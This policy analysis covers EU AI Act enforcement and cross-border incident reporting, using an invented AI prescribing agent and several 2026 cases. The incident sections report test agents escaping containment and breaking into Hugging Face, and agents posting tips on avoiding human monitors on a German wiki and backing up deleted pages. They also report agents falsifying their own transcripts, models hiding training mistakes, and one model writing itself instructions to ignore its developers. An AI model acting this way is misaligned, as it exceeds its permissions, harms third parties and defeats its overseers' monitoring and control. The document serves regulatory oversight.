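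1. Under Article 91, the office can require technical documentation, summaries of training data and other information.
2. If that is insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists formally warns of a serious risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. It can demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code.
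3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Before the second or third step, the office may open a "structured dialogue". If the developer offers commitments that deal with a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by promising to change their conduct.

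The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for refusing to answer at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whereas The EU AI Act Newsletter, summarising the same article, puts it at 3%. The newsletter's figure matches Article 101 as the EU adopted it in 2024, which sets a single maximum for refused requests, refused access and other breaches. A lower maximum for refusals would have given a developer with something to hide a reason to withhold the information and pay the smaller fine.

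These powers reach the developer in C if it sells its model in the EU, but not the firm in B, whose duties as the provider of a high-risk system the EU has postponed. Even an EU member state that hosted the prescribing agent could therefore get an answer about the model long before it had a statutory right to the agent's instructions and logs. The powers may also not reach older models for a while. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period, which under the Act runs until August 2027. A ministry that insists on a fixed model version for stability could end up with one of these older models.

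The office is also short of staff. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety, according to Agence Europe. Christoph cites a recommendation that the teams supervising general-purpose models grow to at least 160 by 2030. An open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* objects that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check their claims. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of the most advanced models, a form of testing on which the AI Office was still seeking outside advice.

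### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

For a year before August 2026, developers of the most advanced models had to comply with the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission could not yet enforce it. During that year, the AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. After the July 2026 break-ins by agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing, both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

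The Commission sent its first formal requests in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described them in an interview with Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some developers of the most advanced models, whom she did not name, had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

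The companies' names became public on 9 October, when dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), Virkkunen had confirmed this in an interview and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. The same day, Euronews linked the requests to the July incidents.

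The Commission most likely wrote to the two companies in August and identified them in October. Some later reports, including *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), therefore date the requests to October, but the topics in the Dublin speech are the ones Virkkunen had described in August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes her telling the Act's scientific panel in October that the "first" requests had gone to the most advanced developers around the world.

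The Commission later sent both companies a second round of questions, according to a report summarised in Uuk's newsletter of 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's sources, cited by Stanciuc, also describe requests for details of the breaches and any European victims. Those requests fit the second round better than the first, so Bloomberg's October date may be the date of the second round.

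On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened proceedings or found that either company had broken the law.

Statutory powers are better suited to changing how a developer behaves in general than to finding out why patients fainted last month, because using them can take years. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly because X had withheld data from researchers. That is fast by regulators' standards but slow for a health ministry. If C replaces its model every four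 months, it would go through six versions in those two years.

### Whether the AI Act covers tests that escape

The companies may argue that the Act does not apply to the two July incidents. The Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, and both incidents occurred during tests.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly excludes development and testing. He thinks its drafters never envisaged escapes, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to count an escape as putting an agent into service. Much of the text supports this view. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face when its agents broke in. The definition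 of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release. The exemption for development and testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that term means deliberately trying a system out for its intended purpose, which hardly describes a break-in.

An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one.

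The Commission has a better argument based on the duties that apply to the most powerful models. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that the code of practice under the Act, which both companies signed, requires them to assess and reduce serious risks along the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Carelessness during a test could then breach a duty that applies to the model once it is on the market. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument works for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, but it is much weaker for one that never goes on sale, which may be the case for the now deactivated internal model that ran most of OpenAI's agents. A few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe,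 those tests did not come before its release, so the exemption would be hard to apply.

Pistillo also thinks that the Act arguably covers most internal use of models, even if the company never sells them, but that testing before such use arguably remains exempt. The Act covers systems supplied "for own use in the Union", and one of its recitals treats a model as on the market once the developer has built it into a system that it puts into service. A separate exemption for science covers only systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Nobody knows how courts will interpret "in the Union", so it is unclear whether the Act would cover an agent that worked only for staff in California.

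If the Act is read as imposing legal duties when a model escapes, companies may run fewer of the dangerous tests that reveal what a model can do. If it isn't, a developer could keep its most capable model in testing for a year without being accountable to anyone under the Act, even if the model attacked European companies during that time.

The Commission has a stronger legal basis for questioning the companies than for fining them over the July escapes. Both companies sell general-purpose models in Europe, so the Commission can ask how they secure, test and monitor those models, whatever a court later decides about the escapes. A fine for the escapes would probably go to the EU's Court of Justice.

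The same boundary is hard to draw in medicine. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* says that clinical testing could count as real-world testing and fall under the Act, while technical checks unrelated to a clinical purpose may still count as development. It lists possible ways around the law, including offshore deployment and silent data capture on site. In the invented case, B might run a new version of the agent alongside the approved one, feeding it real patients' charts but not sending its prescriptions, and call this research. A's ministry can avoid a dispute over whether this is research by applying its conditions to any version, released or not, that reads a chart or contacts a pharmacy in A.

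### What A can do without a statute

The ministry has no contract with C. Suppose that after the patients faint, it wants C to provide the date of every model change, the results of any dosing tests on the old and new versions, and a list of failures C already knew about.

The simplest way for the ministry to obtain information is through a contract with B. Before signing, the ministry should read the confidentiality clause in B's contract with C. If the clause forbids disclosure to regulators, B should renegotiate it or get a letter from C promising to answer the ministry directly. B's bargaining position is strongest before it builds the agent around C's model.

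The contract should also say what happens when no answer comes. If the ministry pays B €500,000 a month and holds back 10% until an annual review, it will hold €600,000 after a year, from which it can deduct an agreed sum for each missed deadline without going to court in B. It can't penalise C this way, but B will lose money whenever C doesn't answer, which gives B a reason to press C or look for another supplier.

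The second route is to use access to A's market as leverage. The ministry cannot exclude C from a country where C does no business, but it can refuse to authorise agents built on models whose developers won't answer health regulators. The Mythos episode suggests that this can work when developers compete, since OpenAI came forward while Anthropic held back. It works less well if only one model is good enough. The ministry would then be giving up better care for some patients to get information, and it should estimate how much those patients would lose before making the threat.

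The third route is to go through a government that can compel C to provide information. If C sells in the EU, the AI Office could ask about the same model, although it chooses its own cases and has no duty to investigate on A's behalf. The courts and regulators in C's home country may be more useful. For example, if C were based in the United States, a federal statute (28 U.S.C. § 1782) would let the ministry ask an American court to order C to produce evidence for use in a foreign tribunal. The US SAFE WEB Act also allows the Federal Trade Commission to use its investigative powers to help foreign agencies with consumer protection cases. The court and the Commission could each refuse, and the ministry would need a real case and a precise request. A request for "all documents about safety" would probably fail, while one for "dosing tests run on the version released on 1 June" might succeed.

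The ministry should start all three at once, because it will get B's logs within days under the contract, while a foreign court may take months. What it learns early will also help it make the later requests more precise. If B's logs show that the doses began to rise on the day of a model change, the ministry can ask an American court for information about that change alone.

### Conflicting laws, trade pressure and firms without local assets

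C may answer, sometimes correctly, that its own law forbids disclosure. For example, China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, which may affect the Chinese companies that the Commission has written to. Under the American order, a developer could hold classified assessments of its model that it is not allowed to show to foreigners. D's privacy law may protect the logs on B's servers.

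Courts do not always accept this answer. In the *Aérospatiale* case of 1987, the US Supreme Court held that American courts could still order a French manufacturer to produce evidence despite a French law against such disclosures. The company then has to choose which country's law to break, and it will usually obey the country where it has more to lose, which will rarely be A. A's ministry will get further by asking C to name the law it relies on and to supply everything that law does not cover. The ministry can also avoid the problem by testing the finished agent itself, since no foreign secrecy law applies to the results.

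Political pressure can deter a government from asking a foreign provider for information. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) expects the Commission's new powers to strain its already tense relations with American AI companies. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Shortly after the Commission fined X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law behind the fine, from entering the country. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has nonetheless pledged to keep enforcing the EU's rules, but it also notes criticism within Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement.

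A country of two million people is less able to resist foreign pressure. It can lower the risk of retaliation by asking every supplier, including its own firms, the same questions, and by asking only about patient safety. This makes an accusation of discrimination harder to sustain. A threat of tariffs may still work, because the trade minister may care more about exports than about one prescribing agent. Questions in a routine licence are less vulnerable to such threats than a special investigation into a famous company, because no minister has to decide to send them.

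Finally, a company with no offices or assets in the country can ignore a fine. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. Courts have long refused to collect other countries' penalties, so A could not expect a court in C to collect its fine. Even the regulator of a large market can struggle to get answers. The law firm Sorainen reports that, in a case outside the AI Act, the Commission took the preliminary view that the online retailer Temu had failed to comply with several requests for information.

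The AI Act deals with part of this problem by requiring most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative gives officials a local contact but may have almost no assets. A's ministry can require B to appoint a representative and to keep a deposit in a local bank. It can also have B agree to arbitration, because courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitral awards under the New York Convention of 1958. The ministry can therefore enforce a contractual debt in B's home country, which it usually cannot do with a fine.

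None of this gives the ministry any power over C, which has signed nothing. But the ministry can decide in advance how to respond if C doesn't supply information. For example, the authorisation could restrict the agent to renewals whenever C takes more than ten working days to supply information about a model change. The ministry wouldn't need to prove that C did anything wrong or find a court willing to hear the case, and patients would be safer while it waits for the information.

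## Reporting incidents that cross borders

The ministry can restrict the agent while waiting for C to answer, but only once it knows something is wrong. A's hospitals may need months to connect fainting patients with a change in an AI model, while an engineer in B or C may have noticed the fault in the first week. A duty to report incidents requires the company to disclose the fault without being asked.

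### The parts of a reporting duty

A law that requires incident reports has to specify who must file them. C may discover that its model misreads one laboratory's results, B may find rejected orders in its logs, and a clinic will see the patient. If the law binds only one of them, the reports will cover only what that party can see.

The law also has to define a reportable event. A death caused by a wrong dose is an easy threshold to apply, but it means nothing is reported until a patient has died. Requiring reports of "unexpected behaviour" would bring them in earlier, but a great many would be about trivial events.

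A reporting deadline has little effect unless the law specifies when it starts. Suppose a patient collapses on 1 March. B receives a complaint on 10 March, traces the collapse to its agent on 2 April, and hears from its lawyers on 20 April that the event meets the legal definition. A fifteen-day deadline could expire on 16 March, 25 March, 17 April or 5 May, depending on which of these events starts it.

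The last choices are who receives the report and how much of it the public sees. A report filed with country C's government may never reach country A. Publishing the report would warn other clinics, but could also reveal a patient's history or an unfixed weakness.

### The main laws and frameworks

By July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

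| Instrument | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
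| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it, to the same bodies | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national market authorities | The same harms as Article 55 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements |
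| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to a state office | The same definition as California's | 72 hours |
| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone, voluntarily | Events that caused harm, and hazards that plausibly could | None |

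Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26. The firm in B trains no such model, so neither law requires it to report anything. C may have to report, though it knows much less about patients than the firm does.

The fixed deadlines for general-purpose models come from the code of practice, and they run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, attributes deadlines of 15 and two days to Article 55, but Article 55 only requires developers to report "without undue delay", so a developer that hasn't signed the code can argue about what "undue" means.

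Article 73 fits the prescribing agent more closely. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that an indirect link between the system and the harm would be enough to make an incident reportable. The Commission's example is a wrong medical analysis that injures someone only after a clinician acts on it. A company could file an incomplete first report to meet the deadline, but would have to tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that might affect the investigation. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and as WSGR Data Advisor notes, the EU has postponed the main rules for those. Even once those rules apply, companies in sectors with equivalent reporting rules would use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights. If the agent is a medical device, reports of fainting patients would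 go through the EU's medical-device rules, which already apply and have similar deadlines.

The American laws set a much higher bar. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. That harm ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

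The OECD framework, published in 2025, has no legal force. It lists 29 items for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, so that records from different countries can be compared. A ministry could use it as a reporting form, but would have to create the duty to report and set the deadline itself.

Suppose the agent's doses killed twelve people in A. None of these instruments would require anyone to tell A's ministry. C might have to notify the AI Office if it sells its model in Europe. It would probably not have to report to California, because a badly calculated dose is neither a stolen model nor, in any ordinary sense, a loss of control. The ministry therefore needs a reporting condition in its own authorisation, and it can draw on two incidents from 2026 when drafting one.

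### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the breach, and the rest come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in OpenAI's training runs reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this around that time |
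| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about a hacking evaluation | On-call staff traced the activity and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI took an internal service offline after finding that an intruder had administrator control | Responders knew of the compromise; the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp that agents had been communicating |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resumed | |
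| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI had not noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system | Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI knew of the breach but not of its own part in it |
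| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation | OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved internally |
| 20 July | The companies found the same stolen credentials in both investigations | Both knew that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI identified itself publicly as the source | Everyone |

For four days, the public knew that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI, which ran the agents, did not know they were its own. Hugging Face had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and still couldn't identify the model. Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done, but only OpenAI could match those actions to its test runs.

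The first public accounts were also incomplete. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had got into four accounts on four other services (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Any organisation that learned of its involvement from that update had lost a week in which it could have changed its passwords.

### When the deadlines would have expired

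Forlini, citing Reuters, writes that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. If OpenAI became aware of it on 18 July, the code's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches expired on 23 July, and its fifteen-day limit for reporting other serious harm expired on 2 August.

OpenAI's technical report puts the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, not 18 July, and states that the day's activity was not linked to Hugging Face until 20 July.

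| Assumed date of awareness | Five days end on | Fifteen days end on |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, the start of the weekend in Reuters' account | 23 July | 2 August |
| 19 July, the first alert | 24 July | 3 August |
| 20 July, the link to Hugging Face | 25 July | 4 August |

Under the code, the count starts on the day a developer learns that its model was involved, so 20 July is the best-supported start date. The evidence comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in a late date, but Hugging Face took part in the exchange that established the link and could have contradicted OpenAI's account. Under a law that started the count when the developer learned of the event itself, the date would be earlier, because OpenAI had read about the breach by 17 July.

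The choice of date made no practical difference here, because OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly on 21 July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told the AI Office. A Commission official reportedly said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. The quotation appears in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a repost of unclear origin, so it is weak evidence for the exact order of events.

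The longer delay came before any reporting deadline had started to run. Nine days passed between the first intrusion into Hugging Face on 11 July and the discovery of its source, and a shorter deadline would not have reduced that time.

### Whether any law required a report

Article 73 did not apply, because OpenAI was testing models, not supplying a high-risk system. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. That leaves Article 55 and California's SB 53 as the rules that could have applied.

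Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the breach was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future breaches may not be. One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts testing before release. Another, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, is that Article 55's duties begin only once a developer has placed a model on the market. OpenAI never released the internal model that did most of the damage. If that model had acted without GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that it didn't have to report to the AI Office, though Hugging Face would have suffered almost the same harm.

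Whether the breach caused "serious harm to property" is also debatable. The agents copied private code and data, and Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but nobody has put a figure on the loss. This question does not arise for companies that signed the code, such as OpenAI, because the code has a separate category for cybersecurity breaches.

Under California's law, only the deception category could apply, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met all of its conditions. They accepted that the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company, but were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public reports in July did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which makes deception easier to argue. The condition that the incident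 show "materially increased catastrophic risk" is still hard to meet, because the damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

Arnold and Llerena also object that such a law requires a company to establish deception and catastrophic risk before it owes a report, even though officials want the report so they can find out about both. Officials would have learned little even from a mandatory report, since the state laws require not much more than a date and a short summary.

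### The German wiki

The second case began before the first and took much longer to surface. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the timeline outside researchers reconstructed. The last two entries below come from later reports by The Next Web and Nolan.

- **24 May:** Agents began posting on DseWiki, a dormant German site about programming.
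- **2 June:** A human moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up as spam.
- **16 June:** Activity exploded, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- **22 June:** The activity stopped, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.
- **4 September:** The researchers published their findings. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.
- **5 September:** OpenAI confirmed the incident.
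- **7 September:** The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI.

The Next Web counted about 18,000 posts by the agents, many of them answers to test questions and tips on avoiding human monitors. When the moderator deleted pages, agents made backup copies.

OpenAI probably knew long before September. According to Nolan, the researchers' data show that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the wiki, which suggests that staff found the agents and shut them down. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits what unnamed employees told Reuters. A fifteen-day reporting period starting on 22 June would have ended on 7 July, 60 days before OpenAI confirmed the incident.

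However, no fixed deadline clearly applied. The Next Web notes that the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so the case fitted neither the code's five-day nor its fifteen-day category. OpenAI reported it to the Commission anyway. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as taking the matter "very seriously", but he would not tell reporters when the report had arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay, as the Act requires.

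After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Nolan cites one of them as saying that the company refused to answer. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not have covered either event.

Other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in the summer that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc reports.

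### Incidents that a company does not notice

If the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when a company becomes aware of it, companies benefit from looking less. If B never compares its agent's doses with those of other prescribers, it can truthfully say that it had nothing to report. Lawmakers can reduce this benefit by running the deadline from when a reasonable company would have noticed, but a ministry would then have to prove what a reasonable company does, and B could dispute that for a year.

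A's ministry could more easily require B to run certain checks every week, such as counting patients whose dose rose twice in a month, and to sign a statement of the results even when they are normal. A missing or false statement is easy to prove. OpenAI's experience suggests that better monitoring matters more than a stricter deadline. In its technical report, OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, and it assumes that staff would have acted on the alert. On 27 June they had an alert but let the evaluation continue.

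The ministry should also state whose knowledge starts the clock. Before the Hugging Face breach, some of OpenAI's staff had seen agents exchanging messages, but the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood what was happening. If the clock starts only when management knows, a company can delay it by keeping managers uninformed. B's clock could instead start when any employee or contractor who works on the agent records a suspected fault.

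Some harm becomes visible only when reports from many places are combined. An article in Tech Policy Press criticised the EU's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one incident at one time, when some of the most serious risks arise as systems interact and small effects accumulate. Suppose each of 100 clinics in A normally sees one patient a month who has fainted on blood-pressure medicine, and now sees two. One extra patient would not concern any single clinic. Nationally, though, the monthly total would rise from 100 to 200, when chance alone would almost never push it above 130. If none of the 200 patients is seriously hurt, a rule that judges each case separately would require no report. The ministry can avoid this by also requiring a report when the number of minor events is unusually high.

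### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, for instance because a pharmacist refused to fill a doubled dose. The OECD's definition of a hazard covers such events, but EU and state laws mostly do not. Arnold and Llerena want duties to depend on how much officials could learn about risk from an event, whether or not anyone was harmed. The duties would cover unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures, including those in unreleased models, which are often more capable than public ones and run with fewer safeguards.

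The Hugging Face case gives some support to this. On 5 July, OpenAI found that an intruder had taken administrator control of an internal service during a hacking evaluation. With a five-day deadline for reporting near misses, its report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, while a fifteen-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even the earlier report might have changed nothing, because an official would have had one day to read it and persuade OpenAI to pause its tests, and nobody yet knew that Hugging Face was a target.

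Aviation has the best-known system of this kind. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The parallel with AI is imperfect. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, and there are so many pilots that a confidential report is hard to trace to one person. Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, so anyone in the field could guess which one had reported hundreds of escaped agents.

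Reporting every blocked order would also produce too many reports. If the prescribing agent handles 5,000 renewals a day and B's software blocks one order in 1,000, B would file 150 reports a month, nearly all describing the same fault. A monthly table would be more useful to the ministry, with an immediate report only when B sees a new kind of failure, such as the agent trying to use a tool it has no permission for.

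Companies also argue that such a duty puts careful developers at a disadvantage, because those that test more will find more to report. To address this, Arnold and Llerena would let companies submit some information periodically or in anonymous totals, and would set a minimum amount of testing so that no company can avoid reports by skipping tests. Anonymous totals are less useful to A's ministry than to the public, because the ministry has to know which agent made the error.

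### Reports from victims and researchers

Outsiders publicised both of OpenAI's incidents first, so a reporting system that accepts only companies' reports would have missed the earliest public information about them. California's law already requires the state to accept reports from members of the public.

Victims often notice harm before the organisation it came from does, but they lack that organisation's half of the evidence. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, and OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials in its own, but the companies did not compare these findings until 20 July. A public body that received technical details from both could have looked for such matches sooner, if OpenAI had reported the compromise it found on 5 July. In A, the equivalent would be one office that receives reports from patients, clinics, pharmacies and B, and can tell when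 they concern the same version of the agent.

Researchers can find incidents that nobody has reported. After the Hugging Face attack, the Nightingale collective searched the internet for traces of other agents and discovered the wiki posts. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more affected sites after the group published its report, and Fortune (2026) reported several within days. But the volunteers were searching public websites, and no outsider could have found the prescribing agent's errors this way because the evidence is in medical records.

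In a more ordinary example, DseWiki's moderator was deleting the agents' posts by 2 June, three months before the public heard of them. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. A simple reporting form and a duty on developers to answer within a few days might have ended the episode before the 13,000 edits in June. Pranksters could invent such names, so some reports would be false, but a developer can check a report with little effort if it keeps good records of which sites its agents visit.

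Public registers help people find earlier cases, although officials should check the entries. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records both the researchers' findings about the wiki and OpenAI's objection to calling the activity hacking. The OECD's AI-generated entry on the same events, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dates their start to May 2023, three years too early. Another AI-generated OECD entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, gets the dates of the attack right. Officials could reasonably use such registers to spot patterns, but not to decide whether a company had missed a deadline.

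### Fear of liability

A company that reports an error gives patients' lawyers a starting point for a claim. Reuters' sources, as Willison quotes them, said that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted attempts to widen OpenAI's internal inquiry. OpenAI said claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation were false. Whichever account is right, companies have an incentive not to report. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, says the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That is some reassurance, but a regulator or claimant can still use the facts in the report, and the Commission is now considering proceedings against two companies that had told it about their incidents.

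The less likely a concealed error is to be discovered, the larger the fine for concealing it has to be. Suppose reporting an error will cost B an amount *L* in compensation and lost business. If B conceals the error, it pays nothing unless somebody finds out, which happens with probability *q*, and then it pays *L* plus a fine *F*. Reporting is cheaper for B only if *L* < *q*(*L* + *F*), which means that *F* must be greater than *L*(1 − *q*)/*q*. If *L* is €2 million, the fine has to exceed €8 million when the chance of discovery is 20%, but only €2 million when it is 50%.

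A's ministry can't easily collect €8 million from a foreign firm, and the €600,000 it holds back from B's fees would be enough only if the chance of discovery were above about 77%. So the ministry should raise the chance of discovery by using pharmacy records, nightly log codes and a telephone line for patients. It should also lower the cost of reporting by promising not to fine B for an error that B reports on time and did not cause deliberately. Patients should keep their right to compensation, because otherwise they would bear the cost of encouraging B to report.

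The reporting threshold also has to be clear, because a company that is unsure whether to report will often follow legal advice not to. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. It adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. A list of examples would remove much of the doubt. For the prescribing agent, the list might include any dose above the legal maximum, any order sent for the wrong patient, and any hospital admission that a physician attributes to the agent.

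### OpenAI's disclosure framework

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it said the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such events and promised its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had treated the wiki case as misalignment, meaning that a model did something its makers did not intend, but the Hugging Face case as a security incident. That difference may be why one became public within two days of its discovery and the other took months.

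OpenAI published the framework on 16 September, together with reports on six further cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the process. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. If they judge it ready for disclosure, OpenAI publishes it within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, the limit is twelve business days. Complex cases, generally those that involve third parties, take longer. An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

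The framework covers what the laws leave out. The six cases include models that hid mistakes during training and an unreleased model that wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when a case's significance is uncertain. If the twelve-day limit had been applied to the wiki from 22 June, there would have been a public report by about 8 July.

But the most serious incidents have the loosest deadline. The Hugging Face breach involved third parties, so it would have gone on the slow track, as would an error by the prescribing agent that injured patients in A. The slow track makes practical sense because a premature announcement can expose a victim whose systems are still open to attack. OpenAI may publish an early notice in such cases but does not have to.

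The six cases also show how long misbehaviour can go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice that case, a delay that a six-day limit does not shorten.

Nobody outside OpenAI can enforce the framework, and the company decides which track each case belongs on. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hopes to inform shared standards and regulation. A's ministry could act on that hope by copying the framework's scope into B's authorisation and changing the deadlines. B would send the ministry a notice of a few lines within 24 hours of suspecting that the agent had harmed a patient, even if it did not yet know the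 cause. A fuller report would follow within ten days.

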